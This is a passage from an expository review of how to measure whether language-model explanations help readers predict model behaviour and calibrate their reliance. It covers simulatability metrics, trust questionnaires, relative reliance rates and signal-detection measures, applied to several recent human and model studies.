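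In the basic version, called forward simulatability, the researcher shows readers a question and the model's explanation, hides the answer, and asks them to predict it. The score is the share of correct predictions. But explanations often give the answer away. Given the placebic explanation "New York, because that is the city further north", readers would score perfectly and learn nothing about the model. To avoid this, researchers can have readers study a set of questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers to new questions without any explanations. A control group studies the same questions and answers without the explanations, and the difference between the groups' scores measures how much readers learned about the model from the explanations.

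Counterfactual simulatability tests a single explanation by changing the question. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader should then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Whether penguins really can fly doesn't matter, because the test is whether the explanation gave her a correct idea of the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, worked this out for explanations in ordinary prose:

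1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A researcher or another language model writes related questions, known as counterfactuals.
3. For each one, readers infer the model's answer from the explanation, or report that the explanation does not settle it.
4. The model answers the related questions.
5. The researcher calculates precision, which is the number of correct inferences divided by the number of questions that readers thought the explanation settled.

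From the winter argument, a reader would expect the model to answer that Montreal is farther north than Paris, Chicago farther north than London, Oslo farther north than Madrid, and Helsinki farther north than Athens. She could infer nothing about whether Rome has more inhabitants than New York, so that question is not counted. If the model answers Paris, London, Oslo and Helsinki, the precision is 2 / 4 = 0.5. All four answers are correct, but the model's explanation led her to predict two of them wrongly.

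Chen and colleagues also measured generality, the variety of questions an explanation settles. They calculated it as one minus the average similarity between those questions. For example, "all birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly". Generality and precision were almost uncorrelated in their data.

In one of their examples, a sensible explanation fails to predict the model's answer to a related question. Asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80 percent. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still used.

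Step 3 is partly subjective. For example, an explanation from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 might be that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks from this, since the model would compare their lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues told annotators to make a prediction only if the explanation, together with common sense, logically implied one. Agreement between annotators was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

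For longer outputs such as news summaries, readers have to be asked what the output will mention. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that nobody can predict a summary's exact wording. But if a model has explained that a summary should include the key event, readers can predict that its summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

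### Measuring what the explanation adds

A precision of 80 percent may owe little to the explanation. A coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and readers who see only the model's first answer can often guess the next one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares predictions with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

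normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If readers correctly predict 70 percent of the model's answers without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, which means the explanations reduced readers' errors by 30 percent.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no judgments from short descriptions, for example whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two facts, which avoids odd or impossible cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11 to 36.5 percent. The gain varied widely by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas about car accidents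 to 42.8 percent on diabetes.

These figures are evidence that explanations contain useful information, but other language models made the predictions, so they are not evidence that people can use it. Another of the study's results limits what the gain says about any particular model. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. Depending on the family of models, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from between 30 and 36 percent. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from having good reasons for the answer, whoever wrote them. The rest seems to reflect something that a model can report about itself and an outsider can't. (Different models may also reach the same answer for similar reasons, in which case the outsider's explanation would be partly accurate too.)

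Between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of the explanations examined led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve despite that principle.

Some models give inconsistent answers to the same question, which limits the gain that any explanation can produce. For Qwen3-32B, for example, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8 percent. The measured gain was 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

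### A test with people

Hong and Roth (January 2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with people. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom often used language models. They saw a StrategyQA question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote their reasoning. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question.

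The researchers changed each of 50 questions in seven ways. For three of the changes, a different language model wrote new questions freely. The other four followed rules taken from the study of conversation. Of these, one added background facts, and another replaced a key term with a related one, such as "a car" with "a sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" A third changed a word such as "all" to "some", and the fourth added a condition meant to reverse the answer.

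| Type of change | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "some" and similar words changed | 82% | 84% |
| Condition added to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
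| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% |

In Hong and Roth's study, people predicted the model's behavior about two percentage points more accurately with explanations, or some 15 extra correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but even if the predictions are treated as independent of one another, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. The phase with explanations also always came second, so practice alone could account for an improvement of this size. People's average confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38.

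The type of change to the question mattered far more than the explanation did. People predicted best when the model tended to repeat its first answer. Across the full sets of questions, the model changed its answer in 35 percent of cases when the question only gained background facts, in about 40 percent when a key term or a word like "all" changed, and in about half for the other types. Someone who always predicted the same answer again would do fairly well on the first three types in the table without understanding anything about the model. Explanations also can't improve predictions much when the answer is this easy to predict.

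Some questions with added conditions stayed hard because the explanation gave more than one reason without showing which one mattered. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, both because of their shape and weight and because they exist to honour acting. In the changed question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of pins. GPT-4 should now answer yes if shape and weight decided its first answer, but still no if the purpose of an Oscar did. Participants did better when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question.

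Explanations also led some participants to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as "persuasive but not diagnostic" because the detail sounded relevant but did not determine the model's next answer.

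Language models benefited much more than people when making the predictions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two models and about 31 for the weaker. But unlike the participants, the models could decline to predict, and the study counted each refusal as an error. Most of the improvement came from answering more often. In one typical comparison, the stronger model's overall accuracy rose from 66.0 to 80.9 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 percent. Some rows of the published results also list more correct predictions than total predictions, so the exact averages may be unreliable.

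Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implies almost as well as people agreed with one another. In the newer study, however, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, so researchers still need human participants to measure what people understand.

### Whether convincing explanations are better understood

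If convincing explanations helped readers understand the model better, they should have higher precision. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by asking people to rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, based on whether they were factually correct and coherent. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012. Random variation in the ratings cannot easily explain this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its behavior.

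Prose accounts of a statistical model give a more favourable result. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn SHAP's numbers into short stories, the XAIStories described earlier. In one survey, 66 members of the public read stories about a model's predictions, such as whether a student would fail mathematics, and were asked, yes or no, whether each was a convincing interpretation. They said yes in 93.2 percent of cases. Marusich and colleagues write that people found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output, but these participants never saw the SHAP output, so the survey did not compare the two. Marusich and colleagues also give a figure of 90 percent for stories based on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a different result. That figure is also doubtful, since the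 abstract of the journal version, *Tell me a story!* (2025), gives just over 78 percent.

A separate survey tested understanding by having 68 participants play bank employees and answer questions about a model that rated loan applicants, four times with a story and four times with a SHAP chart. When asked to choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons for the model's rating, 83.8 percent were right with a story and 33.8 percent with a chart. When asked how a change in two facts about the applicant would affect the decision, 64.7 percent were right with a story and 48.5 percent with a chart. When asked to pick the statement that matched the story or chart, 67.6 percent were right with a story and 61.7 percent with a chart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

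The 50-point gap on the first question probably overstates the benefit. The researchers had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so participants could find most of the answer in the last sentences. The second question comes closer to testing whether they understood the model, and the benefit there was about a third as large. This result is still the best evidence in these studies that a convincing explanation can also help people understand a system. But it concerns a statistical model, and a language model that explains its own answer has no SHAP numbers to work from.

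The last question asked participants for their own decision on the loan. They agreed with the model 44.1 percent of the time with both formats, so understanding improved without any sign of persuasion. A bank employee can understand why a model rejected an applicant and still think the reasons are bad. But with 68 people and one question of this kind per format, the survey could have missed a difference of 15 points in either direction. Participants also saw different applicants in each format, and one set may have been easier to agree about.

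These surveys cannot show whether the people who were most convinced also understood most, because different people answered the two sets of questions. A story could also be convincing without being accurate. In one published example, GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant lived in his own house, though its input data listed him as renting. Data scientists, who saw the chart as well as the stories, were less impressed than the public and found the stories convincing in 77.8 percent of cases. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts.

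### How the ratings move together

When people rate every quality themselves, the qualities are much harder to separate. CounterEval collected ratings of 30 explanations from 206 people and kept the ratings from 196 of them after checking for careless answers. Each explanation told someone what to change to get a different result from an AI system, such as a higher income prediction. These are called counterfactual explanations, but in counterfactual simulatability the word refers to the changed question. Participants rated the explanations on understandability, trust, overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, fairness and complexity.

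All the ratings correlated significantly with each other, except fairness with complexity. Explanations that people found easier to understand also scored higher on trust and satisfaction. However, the study measured trust with the item "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". This is belief in the explanation's claim, which is closer to perceived persuasiveness than to trust in an AI system.

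Domnich and colleagues think that people graded each explanation as a whole, and the study's design makes this likely. They had tried to make all 30 explanations as clear as possible while deliberately varying the other qualities, for instance by recommending that someone change their age. So average understandability ranged only from 3.92 to 5.58, while satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.21. If the wording was about equally clear throughout, some of the remaining differences in understandability may come from what people thought of the advice. People also rated the eight qualities in the same order for every explanation, and each person gave 240 ratings in an average of 42 minutes. They had about ten seconds per rating, including the time to read the explanation, which is little time to judge each quality separately.

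*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a newer experiment, found the same pattern with charts. In it, 128 people judged charts that explain AI predictions, with and without an accompanying text by a language model. The text raised average ratings of understanding by 0.35 and of trust by 0.26. Results were similar among the 75 people who passed an attention check, so carelessness does not explain them. But both results are self-reports, like the earlier finding that readers thought post-hoc explanations more helpful than reasoning traces.

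### Why ratings can agree when the qualities do not

One reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgments of particular qualities. Suppose a reader's clarity rating is the sum of her general impression of a text and its actual clarity, and her persuasiveness rating is the sum of the same impression and the text's actual persuasive power. If the three components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the shared impression accounts for half the variance in each rating. The two ratings will then have a correlation of 0.5, even though clear texts are no more persuasive than unclear ones.

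Ease of reading can have a similar effect. Text that takes little effort to read feels familiar and clear, and readers may take that feeling as a sign that its claims are true. Psychologists study this effect as part of processing fluency. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) provides some related evidence from people who learned by talking to a language model. Features of the model's writing, including sentence length and readability, helped predict how much learners' confidence rose. The researchers tested these features as a group, so the result doesn't show how much readability contributed.

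People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how everyday things like zips and bicycles work, but became much less confident when they had to explain them in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to the same paper, Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI. After reading explanations of a system's decisions, people felt that they understood the system but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Hong and Roth's results fit this pattern, since their volunteers became much more confident but only very slightly more accurate.

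People can feel that they understand something even when the explanation they were given is false. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites an experiment in which students who were presented with common misconceptions as correct science still reported that they understood the topic well. A convincing but false explanation can therefore raise both ratings while worsening the reader's actual understanding. To detect this, a researcher can ask the quiz reader how well she understands why the model chose New York, have her predict its answer about Paris and Montreal, show her the model's actual answer, and ask again. If her rating drops sharply, she understood much less than she first thought.

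### When clarity is a good reason to be persuaded

Readers can reasonably prefer clear explanations, because they can weigh an argument only if they understand it. The reader who saw "φ = 41.9° against 40.7°" kept believing that New York is farther north because she did not know the symbol. If the model instead writes that Rome is at 41.9 degrees north and New York at 40.7, and that a higher number means farther north, she has a good reason to change her mind. The second version is more persuasive because she understands it. A study that treated this difference in persuasiveness as a bias would penalise the explanation for helping her understand.

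Clarity also makes mistakes easier to find. Readers can notice a false step in a plainly written proof, but if the proof is obscure, they may end up accepting or rejecting it based on its tone. When a person explains something clearly, that can be modest evidence of competence, because people who don't understand a subject often struggle to explain it simply. Clarity is much weaker evidence of competence in language models, because they write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong.

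The winter argument is the difficult case because it is clear but omits the fact that the Mediterranean keeps Rome's winters mild. A reader who doesn't know this can understand every word and still have no reason to object, so making the argument clearer only makes it more persuasive to her.

An experiment can test whether clear writing persuades readers by helping them judge the argument or just by being easy to read. Researchers would write clear and obscure versions of both sound and unsound explanations, then measure how much each version changes readers' beliefs. If clarity helps readers judge the argument, the clear version should be more persuasive than the obscure one when the explanation is sound, and less persuasive when it is unsound. If clear wording instead increased belief by the same amount in both cases, readers would be responding to ease of reading and would be no better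 at telling good explanations from bad ones.

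## How to measure trust and tell whether it is deserved

A reader who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the answer. Researchers measure trust by asking readers how much they trust the model, and reliance by observing whether they accept its answers. The two measures agree only loosely, and neither shows whether the model deserves trust. To determine that, researchers need to know which answers are right and compare how often readers accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

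### Trust questionnaires

Many researchers start from Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) lists questionnaires meant to measure this attitude, including the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, the Trust in Automation questionnaire and the Trust Scale. Many studies instead ask a single question that the researchers wrote themselves.

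Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, averaged 1-to-7 ratings of four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Cronbach's alpha was high, at 0.89. But the first statement is an opinion about a property of the system, and the second assumes that the system can have someone's interests in mind. The quiz reader might think that a chatbot is usually right about geography and not know how to rate the second statement.

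People can also give similar trust ratings to texts that they rank differently when comparing them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with a language model's help. The model's suggestions came in eleven styles, including some with no explanation, some with an explanation before or after the headline, and some with an explanation that the model had deliberately made false. When participants rated their agreement with "I trust this assistant" for each response, the average was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). When they ranked responses side by side, nearly all the differences were significant. They ranked responses with explanations above one that merely mentioned careful thought, and ranked false explanations below the others.

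People usually see one answer at a time, so the ratings are probably closer to ordinary use than the rankings. If so, a false explanation would reduce trust in the model only slightly. But the task had no right answer and participants had nothing to lose, so they may have given a rating of 4 mostly out of politeness.

Asking people about trust may also change their behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test whether filling in a trust questionnaire affects how much people then rely on an AI system. Putting the questionnaire at the end avoids this problem, but people then report their trust after seeing how their decisions turned out. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead proposes asking after every decision, to test whether the trust a person reports after one problem predicts whether they switch to the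 AI's answer on the next.

### How closely reported trust follows reliance

The 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues compared people's reported trust in an AI system with how often they followed its suggestions. In it, 298 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, the same kind of task as in the group's earlier study of switching. A simulated AI system gave a suggestion for each student and was wrong about four of them. Participants then filled in a shortened Human-Computer Trust questionnaire. Their trust scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often their final decision matched the system's suggestion. Among participants who made a first choice before seeing the suggestion, trust had the same correlation with how often they switched.

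A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in reported trust account for about 6 percent of the differences in reliance. Spillner and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct constructs, since two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or 0.7 at least. But the figure probably understates the connection. If every participant had had the same 73 percent probability of accepting each suggestion, chance alone would have given their agreement rates over 15 decisions a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviation was 0.125. The part due to chance is somewhat smaller than 0.11 because some students were easier to judge than others. Still, chance probably explains much of the difference between participants, which limits how strongly their agreement rates could correlate with reported trust.

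Some factors affected trust but not reliance, which is better evidence that the two are separate. Participants who thought they knew enough about university life reported more trust in the system but did not follow it more. With explanations, trust was slightly higher among participants who had made an initial choice (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale) and slightly lower among those who had not (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no significant effect on reliance in either group.

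Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had earlier found signs of the same split in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of an AI that was right half of the time. Half of the participants also saw "bogus" explanations, in which ChatGPT explained why a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had decided the prediction. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with these explanations and −0.55 without. But seven people with explanations ever switched to the AI's prediction, compared with ten without. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment is only suggestive. It does illustrate how little people check explanations. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and no participant remarked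 on it, although they had been told that the AI worked from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

Trust and reliance can differ for good reasons. The quiz reader may distrust a chatbot but still write down its answer because she has no idea herself. She may also trust it in general but overrule it on the one question where she knows better. Neither choice is a mistake, but we couldn't tell that from a high or low trust score.

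### Appropriate reliance

To test whether people follow a model at the right times, researchers often report overreliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance, the share of its right answers that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Reporting overreliance alone can mislead, because a person who rejects every answer, including the right ones, has an overreliance of zero.

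Even with both shares, some apparent reliance may be coincidence, as with agreement rates, because the reader may already have held the same answer as the model. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use the same two-step procedure as studies of switching, which they take from older research on how people use advice. They count only the questions on which exactly one of the two, person or model, was right at the start, and calculate two rates:

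relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times she switched to the model's right answer / times she was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times she kept her own right answer / times she was right at first and the model was wrong

Suppose a reader answers 50 two-option questions, seeing the model's answer to each only after giving her own. On ten questions she is wrong at first and the model is right, and on eight she is right at first and the model is wrong. If she switches to the model's answer on six of the ten, her RAIR is 0.6. If she keeps her own answer on six of the eight, her RSR is 0.75. A reader with perfect judgment would score 1 on both.

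Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI classified half of each person's 16 reviews correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced each verdict. These explanations raised the average RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 percent (p = 0.05), while the RSR hardly changed, going from 71.9 to 69.5 percent.

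Without explanations, participants kept their first answer 71.9 percent of the time when the advice was wrong and 70.4 percent of the time when it was right. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but participants seem to have been reluctant to switch in general, with almost no ability to tell when they should. With explanations, they switched to right advice 38.9 percent of the time and to wrong advice 30.5 percent of the time. That gap is about seven points wider than it was without explanations, which looks like some improvement in judgment, but each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the increase could be chance.

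Participants in the experiment who reported more trust switched more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their RAIR was higher and their RSR lower, by almost equal amounts (the coefficients were 0.06 and −0.05). They filled in the trust scale after the reviews, so switching often may also have led them to report more trust. Explanations raised the RAIR but not trust, which averaged 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them.

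Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is stricter than requiring people to follow right answers and overrule wrong ones more often than before, and their participants did not meet it.

Both rates require a first answer, and asking for one may change how people behave. In the 2025 study of switching by Spillner's group, thinking a choice through seemed to make people less willing to change it. But in the group's 2026 experiment, which randomly assigned people to choose first or not, those who chose first accepted the system's wrong suggestions more often, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by using a control group that never sees the model, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. Suppose 60 percent of the control group answer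 a question correctly, compared with 70 percent of a group that sees the model's correct advice. The advice raised the share by 10 points out of a possible 40, so people who needed it accepted it about a quarter of the time.

### Discrimination and response bias

A reader who becomes more willing to accept any answer will show less underreliance and more overreliance, even if her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, measures that ability separately from her willingness to accept answers.

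The theory assumes that the reader finds each of the model's answers more or less convincing and accepts every answer above some threshold. She finds right answers more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group. Response bias, *c*, is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between the averages. Both can be calculated from two observable shares: *H*, the share of right answers she accepts (hits), and *F*, the share of wrong answers she accepts (false alarms).

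*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and *z*(0.2) ≈ −0.84. A *d′* of 0 means she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives these formulas and describes a positive *c* as conservative, which here means she is reluctant to accept answers. A negative *c* means she accepts them readily.

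Suppose a model gets 30 of 50 quiz questions right. One reader accepts 24 of the right answers (80 percent) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50 percent). Another accepts 15 of the right answers (50 percent) and 4 of the wrong ones (20 percent). The first reader agrees with the model 34 times, compared with 19 for the second, and would probably report more trust. Both have a *d′* of 0.84, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differ only in *c*, which is −0.42 for the first and +0.42 for the second.

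An explanation can therefore have two effects that a simple acceptance rate does not separate. It can make right answers stand out from wrong ones, which raises *d′*, and it can make every answer seem more convincing, which lowers *c*. The reader lowering her standards would also lower *c*, and the formulas cannot distinguish that from an effect of the text. In either case, she has become easier to persuade of both right and wrong answers.

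A negative *c* is not always a fault. The best threshold depends on how often the model is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. A reader should accept an answer when the evidence for it, expressed as a likelihood ratio (how much more probable that evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong), exceeds

(probability that an answer is wrong / probability that it is right) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right one)

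If half of the answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, this equals 1 and the best *c* is 0. If 90 percent of the answers are right, it falls to one ninth. A reader with a *d′* of 0.84 should then accept almost everything, including about 99 percent of the wrong answers, because her own judgment is too poor to improve much on a model that accurate. If 90 percent are right but accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best *c* returns to 0. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and treats reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

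The formulas fail when someone accepts all or none of the answers, because *z* is then infinite. This is common when each person judges only a few answers. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. Researchers can also pool a group's judgments, though this makes *d′* somewhat too low if the group's members have very different thresholds.

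For studies that record a first answer, *Beyond AI advice* calculates *H* and *F* only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. On questions with two options, *H* is then the RAIR, and *F* is one minus the RSR. The averages in the hotel experiment then give a *d′* of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. The values of *c* are 0.56 and 0.40, which confirms that participants in both groups were reluctant to switch.

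### Do reasoning traces inform or only persuade?

The May 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how much these measures can add to a study's own conclusions. In their abstract, they call reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. According to the abstract, only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

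Five groups of 25 people judged a model's answers to eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of text: a post-hoc explanation, a two-sided explanation, a summary of the reasoning trace or the full trace. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They mostly could not work out the answers themselves, so they often had to rely on the text alone.

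The first two columns of figures below are the published acceptance rates, and the others follow from them.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 44% |
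| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 41% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 44% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 42% |

People who saw the full trace told correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly. The groups differed in response bias. The trace made people more willing to accept an answer than they were with no explanation, while the two-sided explanation left their willingness about the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns more generally that designs that produce similar accuracy can still change how much evidence people require before they act.

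The table therefore supports only half of the abstract's description of traces, which were persuasive but also seem to have been informative. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, to 75 percent, and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, at 54 percent. If the trace had only made people readier to accept answers, with *d′* staying at 0.16, the same rise for right answers would have meant accepting about 70 percent of the wrong ones. Post-hoc explanations fit the description better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers much more.

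The paper also states that only with the two-sided explanation did people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. By its own figures, however, they also did so with the summary and the full trace. With the summary, people accepted 66.0 percent of right answers and 51.0 percent of wrong ones, compared with 60.4 and 54.2 percent with the answer alone. With the full trace, acceptance of wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower than with the answer alone.

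Palod and colleagues emphasize what they call false trust. Their published percentages fit together only if this means the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the last column of the table. By this measure, false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. The same holds among participants who said they could not solve the problem, with rates of 54.3 percent for the answer only, 45.9 percent for the two-sided explanation and 43.9 percent for the full trace. Saying that traces "engender" false trust is therefore misleading if the comparison is with a bare answer.

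Every group in this experiment was too ready to accept answers, but this did little harm. Half of the answers were wrong and both kinds of mistake counted equally, so the best value of *c* was 0. With a *c* of 0 and the same discrimination, the groups that saw a trace or a post-hoc explanation would have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so their main problem was poor discrimination. This readiness to accept would matter more if a wrong answer could do serious damage, as in medicine.

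### How certain the comparison is

All these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so its 95 percent margin of error is about ten percentage points. The margin is about 0.35 for each *d′* and about 0.5 for the difference between two of them. The largest gain in *d′* over the answer alone is 0.42, for the trace, with a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Pooling all four explanation groups gives a gain of 0.32, with an interval that still includes zero, from about −0.1 to 0.7. The largest difference in *c*, between post-hoc explanations and the answer alone, is 0.24, with a margin of about 0.25.

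These estimates treat the judgments as independent, but each person made eight of them, and some people accept more readily than others. The uncertainty, particularly about response bias, is therefore probably greater than estimated. Half of the judgments also concerned the same four problems, and different problems might have given different results.

The figures are thus too imprecise to show whether traces are as good as two-sided explanations or worse, or that any of the texts beat a bare answer. At most, they support the claim that people with some kind of explanation did somewhat better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Supporting the abstract's contrast between texts that inform and texts that only persuade would take a much larger experiment.

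### Whether people know which explanations help

Participants' opinions of the explanations did not match how well they judged the AI's answers with them. They most often said that post-hoc explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (83.0 percent), followed by two-sided explanations (72.4 percent), and least often said so of full traces (56.5 percent). Yet the group that saw full traces had the highest *d′*. A developer who chose the format by asking users would pick post-hoc explanations, which had the second-lowest *d′* of the four formats and made people most willing to accept the AI's answers.

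The ratings also suggest how traces might have helped people judge the answers. When participants said that a trace had helped them, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they said that a trace had not helped, they accepted about 53 percent of the right answers and 22 percent of the wrong ones. They may have taken rambling or contradictions in a trace as signs of a wrong answer, signs that a polished explanation would lack. But they rated each text after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

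Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations which convince people better make them worse at spotting errors, but their figures show this only for traces and summaries. With post-hoc explanations, participants judged 59.6 percent of the answers correctly when they found the text helpful and 50.0 percent when they did not. With two-sided explanations, the figures were 64.0 and 50.9 percent. The lower figures are rough because few people called these texts unhelpful, but the results give no reason to think that finding an explanation helpful is in itself a sign of worse judgment.

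## How to design a study that separates persuasion from information

To tell whether an explanation informed readers or only made them more willing to agree, a researcher needs both right and wrong answers, control groups that each leave out one element, and far more readers than most studies have had.

### Questions, answers and pay

The best questions are ones that readers can understand but cannot answer on their own. If a study asks whether Rome or New York lies farther north, readers who already know it is Rome will reject "New York" whatever explanation they are given, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that explanations don't persuade. If the question is about a branch of mathematics they have never met, readers can judge an explanation only by its tone and length, so even a very informative one will look useless. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a good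 question between these extremes: when should people start to claim a US Social Security pension to receive the most money overall? Few participants knew, but one sentence can explain the main rule (people who live long should claim late), and an online calculator provides the right answers.

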